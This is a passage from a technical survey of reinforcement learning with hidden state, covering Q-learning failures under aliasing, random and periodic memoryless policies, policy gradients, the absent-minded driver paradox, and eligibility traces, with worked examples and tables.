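and the learned policy is softmax choice with the same β. They prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of a regularised version of the equation they had derived for ordinary Q-learning. In a test with four hidden states and two observations, the estimates from 25 runs of 100,000 steps approached the predicted values.

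The proof assumes a fixed behaviour policy, and ordinary Q-learning also converges under that assumption, so regularisation isn't what prevents oscillation here. Regularisation helps by producing a random policy, since the best memoryless policy sometimes has to be random. The learned policy still depends on the behaviour policy, and Sinha and colleagues don't guarantee that it will be the best available.

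Suppose the behaviour policy in the switching problem takes A 90% of the time. The estimate for B is then 1.6 higher than the estimate for A, with or without regularisation. Ordinary Q-learning learns a policy that always takes B, which earns −1 per step. Regularised Q-learning with β = 1 learns a policy that takes B about 83% of the time, which earns −0.44. If the behaviour policy had been an even split, the regularised learner would have learned an even split and earned 0. If the learner used each learned policy as its next behaviour policy, it would repeat the softmax calculation above and settle only if β were no greater than 1.

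## When learning settles on a poor policy

A learner that stops oscillating may still settle on a poor policy. Lim and Lee prove that Q-learning with linear features converges if its experience comes from a fixed distribution and the features meet a certain condition. They also give an example where the condition holds but Q-learning converges to a suboptimal policy. Oscillation occurs because the learner's estimates depend on its behaviour, and the same dependence can also keep it at a bad policy permanently. This failure is harder to notice than oscillation because the policy has stopped changing.

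### Three orderings of the rewards

Young and Sutton's three worlds show how closely the two failures are related. From state A, the learner takes either the left path through B and then D, worth 0 in total, or the right path through C and then E, worth 2. B and E share one entry in the value function, and C and D share another, so both paths use both entries, but in opposite orders.

The step out of A has zero reward. The table gives the two rewards that follow on each path, and the fitted entries when the learner goes right with probability ρ.

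| World | Left path | Right path | Entry for B and E | Entry for C and D | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, +1 | −1, +3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | Right if ρ < 1/2, left if ρ > 1/2 |
| Two resting points | +1, −1 | +3, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | Left if ρ ≤ 1/4, otherwise right |
| Worst case | +1, −1 | −1, +3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | Always left |

Each entry is the average true value of its two states, weighted by how often the learner visits them. In the worst-case world, B is worth 0 and E is worth 3, so their entry is (1 − ρ) × 0 + ρ × 3 = 3ρ. C is worth 2 and D is worth −1, so their entry is 2ρ − (1 − ρ) = 3ρ − 1. Left leads to B and right leads to C, so the learner chooses a path by comparing the entries for B and C.

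Suppose the learner in the worst-case world always goes right. It then correctly estimates C at 2 and E at 3. But B shares E's entry, so going left appears to be worth 3, and the learner switches. Once it always goes left, its estimate for B is correct at 0, while C shares D's value of −1. Going right now looks worse, so the learner stays on the left path.

The other worlds differ only in which path the shared entries favor. Sharing always makes the path not taken look better in the oscillating world and worse in the world with two resting points, so in the latter the learner keeps taking whichever path it already takes.

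A smoother choice rule helps in the oscillating world, where a softmax learner can settle on choosing left and right equally often and earn 1 on average. In the worst-case world, the estimated value of left exceeds that of right by exactly 1 whatever the learner does. A softmax learner with β = 1 therefore goes right 27% of the time and earns 0.54. Raising β to 5 makes the learner rely more heavily on its estimates and do worse, because it then goes right less than 1% of the time and earns about 0.01.

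Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic methods 30 times each in every world. One critic learned from full returns and the other from TD(0). In the worst-case world, all three methods consistently ended on the left path. Q-learning at first moved towards the right path, then suddenly turned away from it as its value estimates improved. In the oscillating world, Q-learning kept switching between policies, while both actor-critic methods settled on a random policy.

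They also trained small deep Q-networks on versions of these worlds in which every state had its own range of inputs, so no two states looked the same. Networks with four hidden units learned to go right in all three worlds. Networks with two hidden units were too small to value all the states separately. In the worst-case world, 23 of the 30 small networks settled on estimates that favoured left, and the other seven ended with nearly tied estimates and an oscillating policy. In the world with two resting points, many small networks first approached the worse one, but all eventually left it. Young and Sutton could not tell whether deep Q-networks generally escape such points or whether this result was specific to their set-up.

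### Why full returns do not remove the problem

The entries in the table are averages of full returns, with no bootstrapping. The error arises when the learner looks one step ahead from A and takes the next state's value from an entry that reflects a different path. Young and Sutton proved that a bootstrapped version of the procedure has the same resting points in these worlds, so bootstrapping doesn't change the outcome.

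A learner that instead averaged full returns separately for each action at A would get 0 for left and 2 for right, and choose correctly. Full returns are therefore useful only if the learner uses them to estimate the value of each action it is choosing between.

Even then, learning can settle on a poor policy. In *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (1997), Pendrith and McGarity described a problem in which the learner makes two choices in a row and the reward depends on the combination of actions. The learner can tell which choice it is making, but at the second choice it can't observe which action it took at the first.

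| First action | Second action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

Choosing action 1 both times is best. But a learner that chooses action 0 both times loses reward if it changes only one of those choices, so with full returns it can keep choosing 0 and earn a reward of 1.

One-step Q-learning does worse. Both first actions lead to the same observation, so both get the same estimate and the learner has no basis for preferring either. If it takes them equally often, then at the second choice action 0 is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 and action 1 is worth (−2 + 2)/2 = 0. The learner settles on action 0 for the second choice, while its first choice keeps fluctuating. It gets 0.5 on average, and it drifts to this outcome even if it starts with the best policy.

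Pendrith and McGarity also proved that the best memoryless policy is always a resting point if the learner averages full, undiscounted returns. Their proof compares policies that change the action at every visit to an observation, so it is safe to rely on only when an observation occurs at most once per episode. Perkins's second problem, in which the learner meets the same observation twice, shows why this restriction matters. Pendrith and McGarity gave counterexamples for λ below 1 and for discounted rewards. The result can fail under discounting because the value of the whole policy depends on how long the learner takes to reach an observation, but the learner measures returns only from the moment it gets there.

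### The policy-class gap and the learning gap

A learner that can't observe the full state can lose reward in two separate ways. The policy-class gap is the difference in reward between an ideal controller that observes everything and the best policy the learner can represent. The learning gap is the difference in reward between that best policy and the one the learner settles on.

In Young and Sutton's worst-case world, the learner can represent the policy of always going right, so the policy-class gap is zero and the whole loss of 2 is a learning gap. In the two-state switching problem, a softmax learner that settles on the even split has a policy-class gap of 1 per step and no learning gap.

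A learner can be unable to represent the optimal policy and also fail to find the best policy it can represent. *ConQUR* (2020), a paper on deep Q-learning, describes an example of both from Lu and colleagues (2018). The best policy the learner's features can represent earns 0.5, but ε-greedy Q-learning must settle on one that earns 0.3. The features tie the value estimates together, so a high value for the right action in one state forces up the value of an action in another. Q-learning then bootstraps from combinations of actions that no policy the features can represent could take together, an error called delusional bias.

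The learning gap depends on how an algorithm searches, even when the set of available policies is the same. In *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States*, Russo (2020) compared approximate policy iteration with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to increase total reward. Both methods treated the same groups of states as identical. Suppose that, under any available policy, the action values of states in the same group differ by at most *e*. Russo proved that any policy the policy gradient method settles on loses at most 2*e* per step on average, if episodes can start in every group. Approximate policy iteration can lose about $\gamma e/(4(1-\gamma))$ per step, which is roughly 25*e* at γ = 0.99.

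In Russo's simulation with 200 states, policy iteration found an optimal policy on its second iteration, then got worse and ended up cycling between two bad policies. Policy gradient converged to the optimum. In a second example, policy iteration still failed when it weighted states by how often the current policy visits them. It also needed to change its policy gradually, because a large change makes the old weights wrong. Russo's guarantee is strong only when the grouped states are similar. In the switching problem, the two hidden states reward opposite actions, so *e* is large and the guarantee is weak.

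The guarantee also requires the true gradient, and many implementations leave out a discount factor that the exact formula contains. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives an example in which a single parameter sets the probability of one action in every state. At the first step, this action gives 2 more reward than the alternative. At the second step, it gives 4 less immediately but 196 more by the end of the episode. With γ = 0, the exact gradient counts only the first step, so following it makes the action more likely. The update without the discount factor adds the immediate effects at both steps, 2 and −4, and makes the action less likely. The policy approaches a total reward of −99, the worst possible, although always choosing the action would give +99.

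### A control problem with one unseen coordinate

Actor-critic methods, which are not purely value-based, also follow an approximate gradient, because they judge actions with learned value estimates (the critic). A critic that bootstraps from aliased observations can mislead the policy in much the same way. Gözel (2026) found a case simple enough to calculate exactly where the learner converges.

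The learner tries to keep a quantity *v* near zero. It observes *v* but not *z*, a fluctuating force on *v*. The rate of change of *v* is *z* + *u*, where *u* is the control the learner applies. The cost is a weighted sum of $v^2$ and $u^2$, so it penalizes both deviations and control effort. The learner's policy is *u* = −*kv* plus exploration noise, and it learns only the gain *k*. With a larger gain, it reacts more strongly to the same deviation.

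| Controller | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, observes *v* and *z* | – | 0.199 |
| Best memoryless controller | 1.65 | 0.220 |
| Resting point of the expected actor-critic update | 24.8 | 0.296 |

The best memoryless controller has a cost 10.4% higher than the ideal one, which is the policy-class gap. The policy that learning settles on adds another 35%, which is the learning gap. When Gözel made the unseen force fluctuate faster, the policy-class gap stayed nearly the same and the learning gap grew.

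### How the critic confuses persistence with curvature

The critic estimates future cost as a constant plus a multiple of *v* plus $\theta_2 v^2$. The coefficient $\theta_2$ is the curvature, which measures how steeply expected cost rises as *v* moves away from zero. With one-step bootstrapping, Gözel's formula for it is equivalent to

$$\theta_2 = \frac{h\,\tilde q}{1-\beta c^2}.$$

Here *h* is the time step of 0.05, $\tilde q$ is the running cost per unit of $v^2$ at the current gain, β is the discount per step, and *c* is the correlation between successive observations of *v*. If large deviations tend to persist, *c* is close to 1, the denominator is small, and the critic adds up many steps of future cost for each observed deviation.

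The actor needs an estimate of what happens to a deviation that its own action causes. At the best memoryless gain, the controller shrinks such a deviation by about 8% per step, so the deviation soon fades. The observed values of *v* are much more persistent, with a correlation of about 0.996, because the unseen force *z* pushes in the same direction for around 20 steps. The critic can't attribute this persistence to *z*, so it attributes it to *v* and estimates a curvature of 16.7 instead of the true 1.11.

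For small time steps, the expected update increases the gain whenever the estimated curvature exceeds the marginal penalty for stronger control, which here equals the gain. At the best policy, the estimated curvature is 16.7 and the gain is only 1.65, so the actor moves away from that policy even if it starts there. The gain settles only when it is so high that each action reverses the deviation by the next step, apart from whatever the unseen force adds. This final gain is roughly proportional to 1/*h*, so halving the time step would nearly double it.

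At this gain, *v* stays very close to zero and the control almost exactly cancels the unseen force. Nearly all the cost comes from control effort, so it approaches 0.30, the variance of the force times the weight on effort. Gözel tested five kinds of force with the same variance and essentially the same correlations over time. The resting gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88, but the cost stayed within 7% of 0.30. Unlike the formula for the resting gain, the cost formula therefore doesn't depend on the force being Gaussian.

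Giving the critic *z* during training removes the displacement, even though the actor still observes only *v*. If the actor has a memory, the critic needs it too. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) proves that the policy gradient is unbiased when the critic receives both the full state and the actor's memory, but not when it receives the memory alone.

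### How far the learner looks ahead

Gözel also calculated the resting point when both the critic and the actor use longer returns, controlled by λ.

| λ | Cost at the resting point | Excess over the best memoryless controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.296 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.292 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 0.270 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 0.223 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.220 | 0.1% |

The excess barely changes up to λ = 0.95, then falls almost to zero between 0.98 and 0.99. Each λ has only one resting point, which moves continuously from the high gain towards the best gain as λ increases.

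The excess depends on how long the returns are relative to how long the unseen force lasts. At λ = 0.9, the learner adds up actual costs over about 0.5 units of time before relying on its critic, while the force has a correlation time of 1. At λ = 0.99, it adds up costs over about 4 units, long enough for the force to fade. Across the settings Gözel tried, the excess fell to half when this span reached 1.9 to 3.4 correlation times. This numerical pattern has not been proved, but it implies that no value of λ is safe in every problem. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the standard problem and 3.9% if the force fades twice as fast.

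A small error remains as λ approaches 1. The gain settles near 1.55 instead of 1.65 because the learner discounts future costs, whereas the evaluation uses their plain average. Pendrith and McGarity's counterexample for discounted rewards involves a similar mismatch.

### Tests with neural networks

Gözel tested whether the calculation predicts how deep reinforcement learning behaves by training agents on the same problem with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. Some agents received only the current value of *v*, while others received the last 32 values, which cover 1.6 correlation times and contain the information needed to estimate *z*. Gözel ran each configuration five times with different random seeds, for 10 million steps per run.

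| λ | Predicted cost | Median cost, current value only | Median cost, last 32 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| 0.99 | 0.223 | 0.234 | 0.227 |

Changing λ made a large difference, while stacking 32 frames made almost none. No run of either kind beat the best memoryless controller, although the stacked agents had enough information to do so. The network evidently didn't learn to use the past observations in its input. Agents that observed the full state found the known optimum, so the implementation could solve the problem.

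Gözel had expected the explanation for the failure at λ = 0.9 to be that the agents' exploration noise shrank too much late in training. Before the runs, Gözel wrote down the prediction that stacked agents would keep the good policy if the noise stayed fixed. None of the five did, and their final costs were between 0.344 and 0.360. Reducing the learning rate to a quarter didn't help. With the same fixed noise and λ = 0.99, four of five kept the good policy. Varying the noise level across two orders of magnitude had no clear effect on how many runs drifted to a high gain.

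The theory describes the average update, and Gözel doesn't prove that an actual learner converges to the calculated resting point. The PPO agents at λ = 0.9 ended with higher costs than predicted. In three of the five fixed-noise runs, the gain rose towards the predicted value, became unstable and then fell to about zero, which the theory doesn't explain.

The experiments also cover only one family of problems and one algorithm, and they don't include recurrent networks. The result for stacked frames is less secure than the result for λ, because stacked agents did match the best memoryless controller at λ = 0.9 in an earlier implementation of PPO, which ran for 4 million steps. The two implementations differ in their initialisation, optimiser settings and scaling of observations, and Gözel has not identified which of these is responsible.

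## When random or time-varying choice beats any fixed rule

Q-learning ends with a deterministic policy, because it takes the highest-valued action at each observation. When the learner observes the whole state, some deterministic policy is optimal, so this restriction loses no reward. With hidden state, a policy that chooses at random or changes over time can earn far more reward than any fixed assignment of actions to observations, and better value estimates can't recover the lost reward.

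### Four ways to act in the switching problem

Singh and colleagues proved this with the two-state switching problem. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, four policies have the following returns.

| Policy | Return from the worse starting state | Return from the better starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −10 | −8 |
| A fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| A and B in turn | 8 | 10 |
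| The action that fits, with the state in view | 10 | 10 |

A learner that always takes the same action succeeds at most once and then fails forever, so its return is at most 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing by a fair coin flip gives the right action half the time in every state, so the expected reward is 0 at every step.

Alternating between the two actions does much better. If the first action is right, the state switches each time the learner switches actions, so every later action is right too. If the first action is wrong, the state stays the same, so the second action is right, as is every action after it. The return in that case is −1 + 9 = 8.

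If the rewards are *R* and −*R*, every number in the table is multiplied by *R*. The coin then beats the best fixed action by 8*R* and falls short of full observation by 10*R*, and both gaps grow without limit as *R* increases. A random memoryless policy can therefore be better than every deterministic one by any amount, and still be worse than acting on the full state by any amount. The alternating policy shows that the best policy may also have to change over time. Singh and colleagues nevertheless left such policies aside. Following one requires tracking how much time has passed, and a learner with memory could use it to estimate the hidden state instead.

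### Best for whom?

The fair coin isn't quite the best choice from either starting state. Suppose the world starts in state *a* and the learner takes A with probability *p* at every step. Writing *x* for 2*p* − 1, its return is

$$x - 9x^2.$$

The return is highest, at about 0.03, when *p* ≈ 52.8%. A slight preference for A raises the expected reward on the first step, when A is right, and lowers it slightly on all later steps. If the world starts in *b*, the best *p* is 47.2%.

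In an MDP, one policy maximises the value of every state. When some of the state is hidden, a policy that raises the value of one observation can lower the value of another. Singh and colleagues proved that the same conflict can arise between hidden states.

"The best policy" therefore needs a definition. Singh and colleagues considered weighting the value of each observation by how often the learner makes it. Call the weighted average *W* and the average reward per step ρ. In the long run, the frequencies of the observations are the same one step later, so

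$$W = \rho + \gamma W, \qquad W = \frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}.$$

Maximising *W* is the same as maximising the average reward per step, whatever the discount factor. Singh and colleagues recommend using the average reward directly for problems with hidden state. In the switching problem, a learner that takes A with probability *p* earns an average of $-(2p-1)^2$ per step, so the fair coin is the best memoryless policy that stays the same over time.

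### The absent-minded driver

In Perkins's second problem, the learner makes two choices at the same observation and earns 0 for choosing action 0 twice, 1 for choosing action 1 twice, and 2 for one of each. If it chooses action 0 with probability *p*, it earns on average

$$4p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = (1-p)(1+3p).$$

This is 1 at *p* = 0, the best fixed action, and 0 at *p* = 1. Its maximum is 4/3, at *p* = 1/3.

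Economists know this curve from the paradox of the absentminded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) named in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver sitting in a bar is planning the trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and on reaching one the driver can't remember whether it is the first or the second.

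A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who never exits gets 1. A driver who exits with probability *p* gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability (1 − *p*)², which gives the same formula as Perkins's problem. The best plan is again to choose the first action, here exiting, a third of the time.

Every trip reaches the first intersection and two in three reach the second, so a driver at an intersection should be 60% confident that it is the first. Given that belief, following the plan from here on is worth 1.6, but exiting with probability 2/3 from here on is worth 1.8. The plan no longer looks best, which is puzzling because every trip was bound to reach an intersection, so the driver has learned nothing new.

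The conflict disappears if the driver decides only about the present intersection and assumes he will follow the plan at the other one. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, or 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 on average. These are equal, so the plan is ratifiable in this sense. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that an optimal plan is always consistent when the decision-maker treats each decision separately in this way.

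Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the bar and on the road do differ, but that no paradox follows. Piccione and Rubinstein answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that they had aimed to point out major problems with the usual model of forgetful decision makers. The dispute doesn't affect the best plan to make in the bar, which is what matters when designing a learner's policy.

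### When randomness can help

Piccione and Rubinstein also give a result that they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If a decision maker never meets the same observation twice in one episode, for any random policy there is a deterministic one that does at least as well.

Random choice can beat every deterministic policy only if an observation can recur within an episode. Suppose the learner makes all its random choices before the episode starts, picking one action for each observation. If each observation occurs at most once, this makes no difference to what happens. But the learner has then picked a deterministic policy at random, and the average return over several deterministic policies can't be higher than the return of the best one. This argument fails when an observation recurs, as it does for the absent-minded driver, who gets home only by continuing and then exiting. No single action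 chosen in advance produces that sequence.

Aliasing alone therefore does not make random choice worthwhile. The best policy in Pendrith and McGarity's two-choice problem is deterministic, and the learner there sees each observation only once, whereas in the switching problem it sees the same observation at every step.

Even when observations recur, the benefit of random choice depends on the rewards. Sinha and colleagues give an example with three hidden states and one observation in which the best policy takes one of the two actions about 39% of the time. In another example, they searched over random policies and found almost no gain over deterministic ones.

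### Learning the right probabilities

A learner that always picks its highest-valued action can't hold an action's probability at 1/3 or 1/2. In *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan proposed storing the probabilities themselves and adjusting them in small steps.

The learner first evaluates its current policy. After each occurrence of an observation *m* and action *a*, it adds up the rewards that follow, subtracting the average reward from each. The average of these sums is *Q*(*m*,*a*), which measures how much more or less reward than usual follows when the learner takes *a* after observing *m*. The sums would be too noisy without any discounting, so the learner discounts distant rewards at first and raises the discount factor towards 1 as data accumulate. Because the learner uses actual rewards instead of its estimate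 for the next observation, aliasing doesn't bias these values the way it biases one-step bootstrapping.

The learner then shifts a fraction ε of the probability at each observation towards the action with the highest value. Jaakkola and colleagues proved that this changes the average reward by

$$\varepsilon \sum_m P(m)\,\Big[\max_a Q(m,a) - V(m)\Big] + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

where *P*(*m*) is how often *m* occurs under the current policy and *V*(*m*) is the average of *Q*(*m*,*a*) over the learner's own choices. The first term is positive unless every action in use is already as good as the best. The remainder, which is of order ε², arises because the new policy changes which hidden states lie behind each observation.

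The switching problem shows why the steps have to be small. A learner that takes A 90% of the time earns −0.64 per step, and the bracketed term in the formula favours B by 2.88.

| Fraction moved towards B | New share of A | Gain predicted by the first term | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.288 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0% | 2.88 | −0.36 |

The last row is the greedy update, which changes the occupancy distribution so much that the learner ends up worse off.

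In practice, a learner can't wait for each evaluation to finish, so Jaakkola and colleagues also suggested updating the values and the policy together. They reported no experiments, but Williams and Singh tested a slightly modified version of the method in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (1998), keeping every action's probability at 2% or more.

| Problem | Average reward of the learned policy | Best deterministic memoryless policy |
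|---|---|---|
| Two-state switching problem | about 0 | −1 |
| Five-way version of rock-paper-scissors | about 0 | −1 |
| Maze of 11 squares | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| Jobs sent to three servers | 0.95 | 0.87 |

In the switching problem, the learner started with a 90% probability of choosing B and moved to an even split. In the game, the moves are scissors, paper, stone, glass and water. The opponent tracked how often the learner had used each move and played the best reply. This record is the hidden state, and the opponent can use it to exploit any predictable policy. The best strategy plays stone and water a third of the time each and the other three moves a ninth of the time each. After 50,000 steps, all five learned probabilities were within about one percentage point of these values.

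The job queue is closer to a practical problem. Each server is fastest at one of three job types and takes 50% longer on the other two. The learner observes the type of the waiting job but not the queue lengths. Always sending jobs to their specialised server places 87% of them and drops the rest, because half of all jobs are type 1 and their server fills up. The learned policy sent about a quarter of type 1 jobs to the server for the rarest type, and placed 95% of all jobs.

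Random choice only partly solved the problem in the maze. In earlier work by Parr and Russell, a learner that used memory earned 0.12 per step in the same maze, more than twice as much as the random policy. Williams and Singh give figures from single runs but report that repeated runs gave similar results.

### Policy gradients

The more general approach is the policy gradient. According to Baxter et al. (2001), the main difficulty is estimating the gradient under partial observability without a model of the world.

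A simple way to estimate it doesn't require the hidden state at all. The probability of an episode is a product of two sorts of factor: the world's probabilities for states and observations, and the learner's probabilities for its actions. Only the learner's factors depend on its parameters θ. The gradient of the expected return is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x_t)\Big],$$

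where *G* is the return of the episode, $x_t$ the observation at step *t* and $a_t$ the action taken. The learner knows every quantity inside the brackets.

Suppose the absent-minded driver exits with probability 1/2, and that probability is the only parameter. Each exit then adds 2 to the sum, and each decision to continue subtracts 2. Half the trips end at the first exit with a payoff of 0, so they add nothing to the gradient. A quarter end at home with a payoff of 4, but they include one decision of each kind, which cancel out. The remaining quarter end at the motel with a payoff of 1 after two decisions to continue, which sum to −4. The gradient is 1/4 × 1 × (−4) = −1, so the driver should exit less often. At a general exit probability *p*, the gradient is 2 − 6*p*, which is zero at the best value of 1/3, and the driver can reach that value without knowing which intersection is which.

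This estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it credits every action with everything that happened in the episode. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by using learned values, but they risk the bias that appeared in Gözel's control problem.

### Local optima

Even an exact gradient leads only to a policy that no small change can improve. In Pendrith and McGarity's two-choice problem, always choosing action 0 is such a policy, although always choosing action 1 earns more. Let *u* and *v* be the probabilities of action 1 at the first and second choice. The expected reward is

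$$1 - u - 3v + 5uv.$$

Action 1 helps only through the product *uv*, which is tiny when both probabilities are near zero. A learner that starts with both at 50% climbs to the best policy, but one that starts with both at 30% ends up at the worse one.

Jaakkola and colleagues guarantee only such a local maximum, and they note that examples are fairly easy to find. Williams and Singh suggest starting from several policies, or adding randomness to the search and gradually reducing it.

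### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

No known method efficiently finds the best deterministic memoryless policy in every case, even when the designer knows exactly how the world works. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that this task is NP-hard. An algorithm that always completed it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size could also be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

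Trying every policy quickly becomes impractical. The version of the maze Perkins used has 256 deterministic memoryless policies. If the learner also uses its previous observation, there are about 4.2 million.

Finding the best random policy is also hard, even though its probabilities can vary smoothly. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011) proved this in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, even for a learner that observes nothing and uses the same probabilities at every step. The best deterministic policy for such a learner is easy to find by testing each action.

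The proof turns a known hard problem about networks into a problem of choosing probabilities. Each node of a network is both a state and an action. Taking an action moves the world to that node, and the learner is penalized if the new node is the same as the old one or directly connected to it. Apart from a constant, the learner's penalty is the probability that two consecutive picks clash this way. The lowest possible probability is 1/*k*, where *k* is the size of the largest group of nodes with no direct connections between them. The learner achieves it by picking each node in that group with equal probability. Finding the best probabilities would therefore give *k*, which is NP-hard to compute.

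The switching problem has the same structure, with two unconnected nodes. The only way to clash is to repeat an action, so *k* = 2 and the best policy is to choose each action with equal probability.

Vlassis and colleagues also found an easy special case. If every action is as likely to move the world from one state to another as back again, and the reward in each state is proportional to the probability of starting there, some deterministic policy is optimal, so the learner gains nothing by randomising.

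Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, showed that for several kinds of POMDP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best. Some of these results assume widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't imply that a typical problem is hard, and Williams and Singh's learner did well on all four of their test problems.

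### Policies that follow a clock

The alternating policy in the switching problem earns at least 8 without any randomness. It is periodic, meaning that the learner's rule depends on the time step and repeats every *L* steps. Sinha and colleagues adapted Q-learning to find such policies.

Their learner keeps *L* tables and uses them in rotation. A step taken at position ℓ in the cycle updates table ℓ, with a target taken from the next table:

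$$Q^{\ell}(z,a) \leftarrow Q^{\ell}(z,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{\ell+1}(z',a') - Q^{\ell}(z,a)\,\big].$$

After the last table, the rotation returns to the first. With *L* = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

To show how much a policy can gain by varying its actions over time, Sinha and colleagues built a problem whose states are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right action earns +1 and moves the learner to the next number. The wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to 1. Action 0 is right in states 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is right in all other states. The learner observes only whether its number is odd or even. With a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that kept track of its position would get a return of 10. Sinha and colleagues checked every deterministic policy with a period of up to 10 and found the following best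 returns.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best return | 4.02 | 4.02 | 7.48 | 6.18 | 8.81 | 7.48 | 9.34 | 8.49 | 9.61 | 8.81 |

Returns rise overall as the period gets longer, but a longer period can still do worse than a shorter one. A policy that repeats every 3 steps also repeats every 6, so the best policy of period 6 is at least as good as the best of period 3. But a policy that repeats every 3 steps may not repeat every 4, so the best policy of period 4 can be worse than the best of period 3.

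Odd periods do especially well here because the learner's observations already work as a two-step clock, alternating between odd and even as long as it makes no mistakes. Adding a period of 3 lets it distinguish six positions in a row, and the first states it confuses that need different actions are 2 and 8. With a period of 4, it can distinguish only four positions, so it already confuses states 1 and 5.

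### What the clock's learner needs to experience

Sinha and colleagues proved that the tables converge if the behaviour policy is periodic and stays fixed. The limits again depend on that policy. Suppose the learner in the switching problem has one table for even steps and one for odd steps, and it chooses A 90% of the time on even steps and B 90% of the time on odd steps. On an even step, the previous action was probably B, so the world is probably in state *a* and A has an average reward of +0.8. On an odd step, B has that average reward instead. Each table gives its favoured action a value of 8 and the other action 6.4, so the greedy policy alternates between A and B.

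These estimates favour the same actions as the behaviour that produced them. An ε-greedy learner with a two-step clock therefore has a deterministic policy it can settle on, which it lacks without the clock. Sinha and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that the learner will settle on that policy, because the theorem doesn't cover behaviour that changes with the estimates.

A clock doesn't help if the learner behaves the same way at every step. A learner that takes A 90% of the time on every step learns two identical tables, both favouring B, and its greedy policy earns −8 at best.

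Sinha and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter in a problem with six hidden states and two observations. They trained learners under three fixed behaviour policies for each period and calculated the return of the resulting greedy policies.

| Period | Best deterministic policy | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.633 | 0, 1.064 and 2.633 |
| 2 | 6.793 | 6.793, 1.064 and 0.532 |

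Adding a clock more than doubled the best achievable return, but two of the three periodic learners did worse than the best learner without a clock. How to choose a good periodic behaviour policy is still an open question.

A clock can even let a learner carry information forward without storing observations. In another of Sinha and colleagues' examples, a signal at the start of a corridor indicates whether to turn up or down at the far end. The corridor has 2*n* identical squares, so a learner that relies on a window of recent observations needs a window longer than 2*n*. A learner whose rule repeats every three steps can reach the correct goal however long the corridor is. It leaves the start immediately for one signal and waits one step for the other. It then moves forward on two of every three steps, so it reaches the junction at a different point in the cycle for each signal, and its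 rule for that point gives the correct turn.

In their later work on regularised Q-learning, Sinha and colleagues combined random and time-varying choice. The learner keeps a table for each point in the cycle and derives a random policy from each one. They proved that these tables converge too, again under fixed periodic behaviour, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best available. Longer periods slow learning because each table receives only one in every *L* updates.

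## Longer returns as a remedy

Longer returns change what the learner learns from, while random and periodic policies change how it acts. They work even if the learner has no memory or clock. With one-step bootstrapping, an error in the estimate for an aliased observation spreads to every observation that leads there. A longer return includes more of the actual rewards before it relies on an estimate, so less of the error spreads.

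### How traces get past an aliased observation

Sarsa(λ) keeps an eligibility trace $e(x,a)$, a number for every pair of observation and action. In the version that Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested, the learner sets the trace of the current pair to 1 at each step and multiplies all the others by γλ. It then computes the usual Sarsa error, $\delta = r + \gamma Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)$, and corrects the whole table:

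$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\delta\,e(x,a) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } a.$$

With γ and λ both at 0.9, a pair that last occurred ten steps ago receives about 12% of each correction. The overall effect is roughly to move each entry towards a mixture of returns,

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)},$$

where $G^{(n)}$ is the next *n* rewards plus the discounted estimate for whatever follows them. At λ = 1 only actual rewards remain, which is Monte Carlo learning.

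Longer returns correct the wrong values that TD(0) learned in the earlier example. Two equally common observations both lead to a third, but a reward of 2 follows only if the learner came from the first. With γ = 0.9, the estimates converge to the following values.

| λ | First observation | Second observation | Shared third observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 1 |
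| 0.9 | 1.71 | 0.09 | 1 |
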